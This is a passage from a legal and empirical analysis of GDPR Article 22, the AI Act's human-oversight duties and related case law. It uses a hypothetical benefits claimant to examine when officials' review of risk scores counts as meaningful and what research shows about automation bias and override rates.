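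The Court dealt with "solely" in a single paragraph, finding the condition met because producing the score was profiling. It treated the scoring itself as the decision, so it did not have to ask how carefully bank employees considered applications. That makes the ruling powerful, but much then depends on the meaning of "draws strongly", for which the Court set no threshold.

One sensible test is how often outcomes follow the score. Suppose the benefits office suspended payments to 480 of the 500 people on its list, although only 100 of the 500 had been overpaid. Officials would have stopped correct payments to at least 380 people, which would be strong evidence that they were following the score. If they first checked payroll records and suspended only the 100 who had been overpaid, the score would have selected the files without determining the outcomes. The rate of agreement is not decisive,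 because officials might have good independent reasons to agree with an accurate model, but an authority that doesn't record that rate will find it difficult to defend its practice.

### Scores that public bodies share or use themselves

*SCHUFA* concerned a private agency and private lenders, and the Court's argument about circumvention expressly referred to a situation with three parties. That reasoning extends easily to one public body that scores people for another. If a tax administration sent risk scores to the benefits office, the office might not know how they were calculated, and Ms A would face the same gap in legal protection as OQ. Nothing in Article 22 suggests that the result should differ because both bodies are public.

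The ruling less clearly applies when a single authority produces the score and acts on it. The benefits office is then responsible for the whole process and cannot say that somebody else holds the information. Arguably, a court therefore does not need *SCHUFA* here and should just ask whether the official contributed anything meaningful to the suspension. But the Court's broad reading of "decision" did not depend only on the number of parties, and the score affects Ms A just as much when it comes from the same authority.

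Austria's Supreme Administrative Court took the broader view two weeks after *SCHUFA*, in a case on the public employment service. The service had planned to calculate jobseekers' chances on the labour market and use the results to group them for different kinds of support. Counsellors were to make the final decision. The court held that the calculation could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined which group a counsellor chose, and sent the case back for findings on that point. The judgment does not bind courts in other countries, but its reasoning fits Ms A's case closely.

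If the official suspended Ms A's benefit after only looking at the score of 75, Article 22 would apply under both approaches, either because the suspension was fully automated in substance or because the official drew strongly on the score, which made the score itself the decision. The office would then need an authorising law. If the official compared her declarations with payroll records and found an overpayment, the suspension would fall outside Article 22 under both approaches.

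### Does "solely" let authorities escape?

Critics of Article 22 object that an authority can easily avoid it by keeping the model and the cut-off, hiring someone to click "confirm", and calling the result an AI-assisted decision. The authority then no longer needs an authorising law. It may also owe the person less information about the system's logic, because the GDPR expressly requires such information "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22. The prohibition would then encourage authorities to use nominal reviewers, who make the procedure look better but no safer.

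The EU's data protection authorities partly answered this objection in their 2018 guidelines, which say that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. *SCHUFA* also helps answer it, because a nominal reviewer who nearly always follows the score is drawing strongly on it. Under the GDPR's accountability principle, the public authority must also be able to demonstrate that its processing is lawful, and a reviewer's signature alone is not enough.

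These answers are legally sound, but they depend on evidence that the affected person rarely has. Ms A sees an official's name on her decision, but she cannot see that the same official confirmed 60 suspensions that morning. Unless a court or a supervisory authority asks for the logs, the label "AI-assisted" may go unchallenged.

Deleting "solely" from Article 22 of the GDPR could mean that any decision for which an official used a calculator or a database would need its own authorising law. A better solution is to attach some duties to AI-assisted decisions as well, as Article 86 of the AI Act and the Framework Convention do. Article 22 would remain as a stricter rule for decisions that no person really makes.

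### Four national answers on discretion

Article 22 lets states authorise automated decisions but doesn't say which kinds are suitable. National laws often rule them out where the authority has discretion, meaning a choice between several lawful outcomes. For example, a statute might say that an office "may" waive repayment in cases of hardship. A program can apply a prewritten rule about hardship, but that rule may not cover the circumstances for which parliament left the choice open.

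Germany has the clearest rule. Under section 35a of its federal Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may fully automate an administrative decision only if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement in applying a broad statutory term. Proceedings under the Social Code follow a separate rule, section 31a of Book X, which allows full automation if nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it. The authority must also consider relevant facts from the person that the automatic procedure would miss. In Germany, Ms A could rely on that duty if she had explained in writing why her declaration was late.

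The danger in her case is that the model estimates whether the office overpaid her instead of establishing it. A rule that bars automation only where a decision involves discretion or a margin of judgement would not stop an office from automating this one, because whether she was overpaid is a question of fact with one right answer.

Finland's rules deal with this better. Since May 2023, section 53e of the Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority decide a case automatically if nothing in it requires individual consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The system must follow processing rules that the authority has drawn up in advance from the applicable law. According to the government's bill, this excludes systems that learn their own rules from data. The person must also generally be able to ask an official to reconsider the decision for free. Ms A's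 model would not qualify, because its points are not based on any rule in the benefits legislation.

In France, senators argued that letting authorities decide solely by algorithm would make them give up their power of assessment. The Constitutional Council rejected the objection in decision 2018-765 DC, because the authority had to define the rules and criteria in advance and gained no power to depart from existing law. Under the limits the Council described, the authority must tell people that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain its main features. It may not rely solely on an algorithm whose workings it cannot disclose without revealing protected secrets. It also may not automate decisions that use sensitive data, even where Article 22(4) would permit it.

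The decision's best-known limit is that an authority may not base an individual decision exclusively on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. Read literally, this limit would not exclude Ms A's model, because its weights stay fixed once training ends. But the authority must also be able to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system processed their case. A simple points model could meet that requirement, but a large neural network might not, even if it were never retrained.

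Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, developed its principles in disputes over software that assigned teachers to posts. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, it welcomed automation for standardised decisions without discretion, but insisted that the people affected and the courts must be able to understand the algorithm. In judgment 8472 that December, it saw no reason of principle to confine algorithms to decisions without discretion, and based three requirements on EU and international sources, chiefly the GDPR:

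- **Knowability:** people must be able to learn that an automated process exists and obtain meaningful information about its logic.
- **Non-exclusivity:** the process must include a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or refuting the automated result.
- **Non-discrimination:** the authority must prevent discriminatory effects and correct the factors that cause errors.

Non-exclusivity could mean that a human must contribute to every decision, or only that a human can intervene when someone objects. On the first reading, Italian authorities may not fully automate any decision, and the exception for authorising laws in Article 22 of the GDPR has little purpose. On the second, the principle adds little to the GDPR's safeguards. The Italian legislature has since written all three principles into Article 30 of the 2023 public contracts code, but outside public contracts their authority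 still comes from the case law.

An authority that wanted to use one automated system in all four countries would therefore have to redesign its procedures as well as the software. Finland's rule would probably be the hardest to satisfy with a learned model, and Italy's would probably be the hardest to satisfy with a procedure that doesn't allow for human involvement.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

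On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The AI part has since become the regulation that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The data part, which includes the changes to Article 22, is still a proposal.

The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of situations in which a controller may take them. The list would have consisted of the right's three exceptions. The Commission also wanted to specify that a fully automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

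The practical effect on public authorities would probably have been modest, because they would still have needed an authorising law with safeguards, and the point about contracts mainly concerns businesses. But replacing a prohibition with a list of permitted cases could have mattered in court, because judges tend to interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might have been less strict with a list. The prohibition in principle also supported the Court's reasoning in *SCHUFA*.

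The rewrite met early resistance in the Council, where the governments of the Member States negotiate. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By 22 June the Presidency had presented five compromise texts, as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records, and the latest amended fourteen articles of the GDPR. The February removal is good evidence of where the governments stood on Article 22 at the time, but it does not by itself settle what they will accept in a final deal. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that they had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October.

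Parliament has been slower. Its industry and civil liberties committees published a joint draft report in June. The draft largely kept the safeguards on automated decision-making proposed in an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members then tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy, according to *Ranking*, an analysis by the privacy organisation noyb. In early December 2026, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its negotiations because of divisions within its largest political group, the EPP. Until Parliament and the Council adopt a common text, authorities must comply with the current Article 22.

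## What must the human do for oversight to count?

European law gives people two separate jobs when a public authority uses AI. The GDPR concerns the person who takes the individual decision, because if nobody contributes meaningfully, the decision is fully automated and Article 22 applies. The AI Act concerns the person who supervises a high-risk system while it runs. Officials and suppliers tend to call both jobs "human oversight", and in a small office the same person may do both, but an authority can still comply with one rule and break the other.

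In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) separate the two roles by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If Ms A's benefit continues until an official approves the suspension, the decision requires the official, a role they compare to a gate. If the suspension takes effect unless somebody stops it, the person can only correct the outcome, a role they compare to a switch. A compulsory signature is a gate even if the official signs without reading. The test therefore identifies someone's role but not how well they perform it, which depends partly on their abilities, information and authority.

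Suppose an official checks Ms A's declarations against payroll records, telephones her and then decides. Article 22 doesn't apply, because a person has really made the decision. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the office could still be in breach of them if nobody there knows what the model can and cannot predict, tracks whether it flags single parents too often, or has the power to switch it off.

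Now suppose the office has a trained supervisor who watches the system, checks a sample of flags every week and can halt the scoring at any time. Payments still stop automatically for everyone who scores 70 or more. This may be good supervision under the AI Act, but nobody took part in the decision to suspend Ms A's payments, so the office still needs an authorising law under Article 22. The weekly check may improve the model for later cases, but it happens after her payments have stopped.

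### What data protection authorities expect of the decision-maker

The GDPR does not define meaningful human involvement. The usual criteria come from the EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a paper from the Dutch data protection authority, quotes the guidelines' rule that oversight of a decision must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

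Authority means the official can leave Ms A's payments running. An office can formally grant this power but discourage its use, for example by requiring a manager's approval to reject a flag but not to confirm one. The Dutch paper therefore called for reviewers to overrule the system when a case warrants it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

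To be competent, the official must understand the system as well as benefits law. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, advised the government in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) that the official must understand how the automated process works and how it shapes the final decision. Even an official who establishes an overpayment from payroll records has to know at least that most of the model's flags are wrong, or its score may affect how they read an ambiguous payslip. Understanding the model's individual weights seems less important if the official doesn't rely on the score as evidence.

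A review that only repeats the model's work does not meet the requirement to consider all relevant data. If the official only looks again at Ms A's late declaration, two moves and household, and agrees that they look suspicious, the review adds nothing. The official needs information the model did not use, such as her payslips or her explanation for the delay.

The human must also act after the system makes its choice and before that choice affects the person, according to the Dutch authority's 2024 advice. An official who reviews Ms A's file a week after the software stopped her payments may provide a useful safeguard, but the original suspension was still fully automated. Article 22 treats the right to human intervention as a safeguard for lawful automated decisions, so offering an appeal to a human cannot take a decision outside the article.

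The authority accepted that software may select files without a specific law if an official then decides, with meaningful involvement, whether anything should happen to the person. A request for more information or a foreseeable routine check does not normally affect someone significantly, but an unannounced home visit triggered only by a risk score might. The authority took a similar view of storing the result of a selection, or sharing it with other bodies, without human review. Ms A's office could therefore comply with Article 22 when deciding about her benefit but still breach it by automatically sending her score to the tax administration.

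In July 2025 the Dutch authority published more practical guidance. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes requirements for manageable workloads, enough time, training, and interfaces that present data in context and don't encourage automation bias. Organisations should also monitor how often reviewers override the system. The guidance is not binding, and courts elsewhere may expect less. But it replaces a question about what an official was thinking with questions about staffing and records, which a court can examine.

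### What two Uber cases add

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that its software used dozens of rules to look for fraud and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information.

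Despite this procedure, the court found that Uber had decided three of the four cases solely by automated means. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced those decisions, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, another summary, reports that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver had attended an interview before the deactivation, so the court thought real human involvement was plausible in that case.

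The judgment does not require an interview. Uber lacked evidence from the individual cases, and neither a written protocol nor a second reviewer could replace it. Ms A's office would have the same problem if it could produce its instructions to staff but no evidence of what the official did with her file.

The Dutch data protection authority's fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, announced on 21 August 2026, concerned different decisions. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud, and had deactivated others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority that cooperated in the case, refers to "the complete absence of human intervention", so the Dutch authority did not have to decide whether any reviewers had done enough. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber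 EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* dates the incidents to between 2018 and 2022 and reports that the Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also argued that the fine was disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

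Even so, the decision is a warning to authorities that suspend payments before investigating. The regulator treated temporary deactivation as significant because drivers lost their income immediately. That reasoning applies at least as strongly to income support, since a person who qualifies for it probably has little else to live on.

Article 22 defines a fully automated decision in the same way for public and private bodies, and the Dutch regulator's 2024 advice on tax and benefits already relied on judgments about Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Still, rulings against a company do not bind a benefits office, and an appeal court may yet annul the fine. The main differences are that a company may be able to rely on a contract or consent, whereas a public authority needs a law, and that an authority has duties under administrative law, such as hearing the person, which a company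 may not have. The size of the fine is also a poor guide to what an authority might face, because the regulator calculated it from Uber's turnover and the GDPR lets each Member State decide whether its public bodies can be fined at all.

### What the AI Act requires of the provider

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must also suit the system's level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

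The provider must supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column applies them to the model that scored Ms A.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that 400 of 500 flags were wrong, and notice if the error rate changes |
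| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a precise-looking score can seem more convincing than it should |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 75 does not mean a 75 per cent chance of overpayment |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Leave a payment running despite a flag |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Halt a scoring run after a faulty data import |

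The second of these abilities is awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They criticise the Act for making the provider responsible for enabling this awareness. The provider can put a warning on the screen, but the bias arises among the deployer's staff, and its causes include workplace conditions that the provider doesn't control, such as the number of files an official has to handle.

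The duty would also be difficult to enforce. Proving that an official relied too much on a score requires knowing the correct decision, which Laux and Ruschemeier point out is often hard or impossible to establish. Ms A's case is easier than many, because payroll records can show whether the office overpaid her. There may be no comparable record for a prediction that someone will commit a crime or overstay a visa.

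Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as using facial recognition to find someone in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A false match could do the most damage in these areas, so the exception could remove much of the rule's practical value.

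### What the AI Act requires of the authority

Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A manager in Ms A's office cannot satisfy this duty by adding "AI oversight" to the job description of someone who has no time for it or no access to the model's error rates. Article 26 also requires the office to follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system and, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider and the supervisory authority.

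If the office develops its own model and puts it into service under its own name, it is both provider and deployer, so it owes all these duties itself. Authorities that build software internally to avoid depending on a supplier may overlook this.

Article 27 requires public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The deployer must describe:

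- the process in which it will use the system, and how long and how often;
- the groups of people likely to be affected, and the specific risks of harm to them;
- how human oversight will work;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for complaints.

The office must notify the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act, of the assessment's results and update the assessment when the facts change. A good assessment of Ms A's model would include how many single parents the model flags and how many files each official can properly examine in a day. If the office planned to have two officials check 500 files in a week, the assessment ought to show, before anyone lost a payment, that they would not have enough time to examine each file properly.

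The GDPR already requires a similar document, the data protection impact assessment, for processing likely to create a high risk. The Dutch authority expects public bodies to use it to explain how they comply with Article 22. Where that assessment already covers a point, Article 27 of the AI Act lets the deployer build on it. The two assessments still have different purposes, and describing how staff supervise a model does not show that an official will make each decision.

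Technical standards should eventually make Article 14 more specific. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight, and the Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 14. Once the Official Journal has published a standard's reference, a provider's system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Laux and Ruschemeier want such standards to refer to current research on automation bias. That would help, but a standard for providers cannot set how many files a benefits office gives each official.

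### Passenger screening: *Ligue des droits humains*

The Court of Justice gave the most detailed judicial account of individual human review in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). The case concerned the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive, under which airlines send booking data to a special unit in each Member State. The data include names, itineraries, payment details and baggage information. The unit compares the data with police databases and predetermined criteria to find passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A person must then review each match individually before the unit passes it on.

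The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the national law implementing the Directive. According to *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation*, the Ligue brought the case before the Belgian Constitutional Court in July 2017, and that court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The Court of Justice upheld the Directive but interpreted it narrowly. States may screen all flights within the EU only if they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise they must limit screening to particular routes, travel patterns or airports where indications justify it. They may compare passenger data only with databases of people or objects that are sought or under alert. After six months, they may keep data only on passengers for whom there is objective evidence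 of a risk of terrorism or serious crime.

The Court also knew that officials reviewing the matches in 2018 and 2019 had rejected at least five out of every six as wrong. That is slightly worse than Ms A's model, which has four wrong flags out of five. The Court held that the system's suitability depended essentially on the proper functioning of the human review. On this reasoning, a state can defend an inaccurate screening tool by pointing to human review only if that review works.

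#### The bar on self-learning criteria

The Directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, so the Court concluded that units may not use self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review. The commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* reports that the Court added that, because AI is opaque, nobody may be able to tell why a program flagged a particular passenger. Passengers could then lose their right to an effective judicial remedy under Article 47 of the Charter.

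The first argument depends on a word in the Directive. Like the French Constitutional Council's limit on self-revising algorithms, it would not rule out Ms A's model. The second argument is broader. A court could apply it to a fixed neural network that a benefits office cannot explain, although the judgment does not say that all such models are unlawful.

The criteria must be targeted, proportionate and specific, and must not discriminate directly or indirectly. The Court also required states to take account of circumstances in a passenger's favour as well as those against them. Ms A's model appears to consider only circumstances that count against a person, since it adds points for a late declaration but subtracts none for years of correct ones.

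#### What the reviewer must do

States must give reviewers clear and precise rules, so that officials in the same unit treat similar passengers alike. The rules must set objective criteria for checking whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in the relevant crimes, and whether the automated processing was discriminatory. The unit must document its processing so that others can verify that the processing was lawful.

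If the reviewer and the system disagree, the competent authorities must, where appropriate, prefer the result of the human review. They may not rely on the automated result alone for a decision that seriously affects a passenger. These requirements demand much more than having an official look at the screen, because the official needs a standard for rejecting a match and the authority must respect the rejection.

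#### What the passenger and the court must be able to know

The Court allowed authorities to withhold the criteria and the program from a passenger during the administrative procedure, but the passenger must be able to understand how they work. The explanation must let the passenger decide, with full knowledge of the relevant facts, whether to go to court and argue, for example, that the criteria discriminate.

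If a passenger goes to court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the program works. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is threatened. A state that withheld its risk indicators even from the judges, as the Dutch state did in the SyRI case, could not meet this standard.

The judgment interprets one Directive on the mass screening of travellers for serious crime, so a benefits office could fairly say that the details don't bind it. But the requirements for review and disclosure rest largely on Charter rights that also apply when the office processes Ms A's data. Her lawyer should therefore be able to use those requirements by analogy, especially the need for written review criteria and for a court that can see how the system works.

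### Ms A's file

Before suspending Ms A's benefit, the official should read her income declarations, the payroll records for the same months and anything she has written about the delay. The official should also see the components of her score and the model's error rate. If the records are incomplete, the official needs the time and the power to request more and to ask Ms A for an explanation while the payments continue.

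The record should state which documents the official examined, whether they show an overpayment and how large it was, and what Ms A said. It should also explain why a suspension was necessary, since the office could perhaps have recovered a small overpayment in instalments. It should state what part the score played. If true, "Selected for checking because of a risk score; decision based on payroll records" would be a satisfactory entry.

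A log could reveal the difference between that and a rubber stamp. Here are two hypothetical versions of the same review.

| Log field | Rubber stamp | Real review |
|---|---|---|
| Time between opening the file and deciding | 40 seconds | Two days, including a wait for documents |
| Documents opened | Score page | Score page, declarations, payroll records |
| Contact with Ms A | None | Telephone call about the late declaration |
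| Reason entered | "Score 75, confirmed" | "Declared income matches payroll; no overpayment" |
| Outcome | Benefit suspended | Payment continues |

One quick decision proves little, because an experienced official can sometimes see immediately that a file is in order. A pattern across many files is better evidence. Suppose the official confirmed 60 suspensions between nine and noon, an average of three minutes each. If those files were a random sample of the 500 on the list, about 48 of the 60 people would have received the correct amount. An official who examined the evidence should have rejected most of the flags, so confirming all 60 would be very hard to explain.

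An override rate can overstate the quality of oversight if managers turn it into a target. Officials who must reject a fixed share of flags could choose them at random, which would make the rate look respectable without protecting anyone. A court or regulator should therefore also read a sample of the files.

The office also has to keep the right records for long enough. The AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs, where they control them, for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Those logs may record when the model scored Ms A, but not which documents the official opened afterwards. The office's case-management software would normally record that. If the office deleted both sets of records after six months and her case reached a court a year later, it would have little evidence that a person had made the decision.

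## Does human oversight correct errors in practice?

The GDPR and the AI Act rely on people to catch a system's errors. Reviewers can fail by following a bad output (automation bias), rejecting a good one (algorithm aversion), or following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype (selective adherence). Most of the experiments described here took place before 2025 and used scores or recommendations, so they provide only indirect evidence about the language-model assistants that offices have adopted since.

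### Experiments on following advice

In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands. Participants assessed teachers with the help of a prediction that contradicted other evidence they were given. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, also varied the teachers' ethnic background and found the same result. However, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place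 shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

These results offer only limited reassurance. The test for automation bias compared advice from software with advice from people, so it showed only that participants did not defer more to software. An official who would wrongly suspend Ms A's benefit as readily on a colleague's tip as on a score of 75 would show no automation bias by this measure. It is also unclear whether the civil servants' caution would last once the scandal had faded.

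The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger study of discriminatory advice, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed addition and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train models that predicted how well a job or loan applicant would do. A "generic" version took gender and nationality into account, and a "fair" version left them out.

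In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants twelve times. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from the fair version and a third had advice from the generic one. Their pay depended partly on how an applicant they had chosen had performed.

The researchers warned the people using the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they still followed it as often as the others followed the fair version. Without AI, the professionals had somewhat favoured women. With the generic version, which graded men higher, they discriminated against women. The fair version removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

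Yet these professionals often went against the system's advice. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, and they earned no more than the people who worked without it. Frequent disagreement with a system therefore does not prove that human oversight prevents discrimination, because advice that people often ignore can still shift a group's decisions against women.

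The study concludes that professionals overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences, but its measurements support the slightly weaker claim that personal preferences influenced choices about equally with and without AI. The advice therefore neither removed the reviewers' prejudices nor made them worse.

The main reason for caution in applying this to a benefits office is that the participants saw only a short profile and a grade and had nothing to check, whereas Ms A's official can ask for payroll records. Still, interviews with 13 of the professionals point to problems an office might share. The interviewees put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, lacked feedback on whether past decisions had been right, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The Commission's own summary, by EU Policy Lab (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough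 to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

### Evidence from people at work

The best-known case of staff catching a system's errors comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there see a risk score for the family when deciding whether a report about a child needs investigating. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where rejecting it required a supervisor's approval.

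The workers had the caller's account and the county's records, so they could notice that a score did not fit the family without relying on the score alone. This plausibly explains why the results differed from those in the laboratory, and it supports the data protection authorities' insistence that a reviewer consider information beyond the system's output.

*From satisficing to artificing* reports Snow's interviews with front-line officials about such tools. Most combined the tool with their own judgement, some avoided it, and few simply deferred to it. Interviews can show how officials understand their work, but officials who defer without noticing will not report it. Log files would be needed to confirm these findings.

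*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together reduced performance in tasks that involved making decisions and improved it in tasks that involved creating something. The pairs also tended to do worse where the AI alone outperformed the person, and better where it did not.

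The review undermines the assumption that adding a person to an accurate system must make it more accurate. It doesn't show that giving officials a system harms their decisions, because an official and an AI together can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the official alone. The distinction between tasks is hard to apply to language-model assistants, because drafting a letter that suspends a benefit both creates a text and proposes a decision. An official might improve the wording considerably and never ask whether there was an overpayment.

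### Override rates

An override rate is the share of a system's outputs that people change. It is a convenient measure because an office can usually calculate it from its own records. The most quoted European example comes from VioGén, the Spanish interior ministry's system for women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Police ask the woman a series of questions, and the software uses her answers to calculate a risk level, which determines what protection she receives.

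Officers may raise that level if they think the danger is greater. A 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020). Eticas, a Spanish auditing organisation, examined the system without access to its software. Its report, *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), takes the same figure as a sign that officers delegate their judgement to the system. At one point it also gives the figure as 95 per cent of *officers*, which is a different claim, because the 5 per cent of changed scores could be spread across all officers.

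We also cannot tell from the 95 per cent figure whether the officers were wrong without knowing how many of the unchanged scores were too low. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that the Spanish government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused to open the algorithm to an outside audit. Spain has since overhauled VioGén (Spain in English, *Spain overhauls 'VioGén' programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence*, 2025), so the 2014 figure should not be used to describe current practice.

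In Poland, the rules may have given job centre staff a different reason to leave an output alone, by making it difficult to change someone's profile. From 2014, the centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, 2 per cent of people were in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many people out of labour-market programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal.

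In the Polish government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres found profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, had already called for a right of appeal after collecting statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewing officials and unemployed people. The government eventually decided to scrap the system. Staff who distrust a result in such a scheme may still have to apply it, so an override rate would largely measure how much discretion the rules allowed.

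Ms A's office shows why the rate should be reported with a second number. There, 400 of the 500 flags are wrong. The table assumes that the office suspends everyone whose flag an official does not overturn.

| What the official does | Flags reversed | Correct payments stopped | Overpaid people let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Reverses 40 wrong flags | 40 | 360 | 0 |
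| Reverses 40 flags at random | 40 | about 368 | about 8 |
| Reverses 400 flags at random | 400 | about 80 | about 80 |
| Checks payroll and reverses every wrong flag | 400 | 0 | 0 |

An official who reverses 40 of 500 flags, all 40 of them wrong, has an override rate of 8 per cent. The office still stops 460 people's payments, although 360 of those people, or 78 per cent, were receiving the right amount. That is only slightly below the 80 per cent it would get with no review. The last two officials in the table both have override rates of 80 per cent, although one of them chooses which flags to override at random.

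A low override rate can also be consistent with good oversight. If 475 of the 500 flags had been correct, an official who found and reversed the other 25 would have an override rate of 5 per cent. The useful figures are therefore the share of wrong flags that officials reverse and the share of correct flags that they reverse. Calculating either figure requires someone to establish the facts of each file independently of the score.

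### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that provide for human oversight of government algorithms and draws a harsher conclusion from the research. He argues that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. As a result, he says, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable without making them safe, and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm.

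On this argument, the office in Ms A's case buys a model whose flags are usually wrong, and critics object. The office replies that an official checks every flag. This satisfies the critics, so nobody asks whether the office should be using the model for suspensions. When the errors come to light, the supplier says its product only gave advice, and the managers say the official had the final word, although the official had one week to deal with 500 files and no say in choosing the model.

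Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to produce empirical evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before anyone uses the system. The public could then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the system only with approval. In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly argues for human monitors only where they have proved effective at preventing harm in the case at hand.

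Article 27 of the AI Act requires a benefits office to describe its human oversight in a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first using an AI system, but the office need not test that oversight or obtain public approval. It could therefore meet this requirement by accurately describing oversight that doesn't work.

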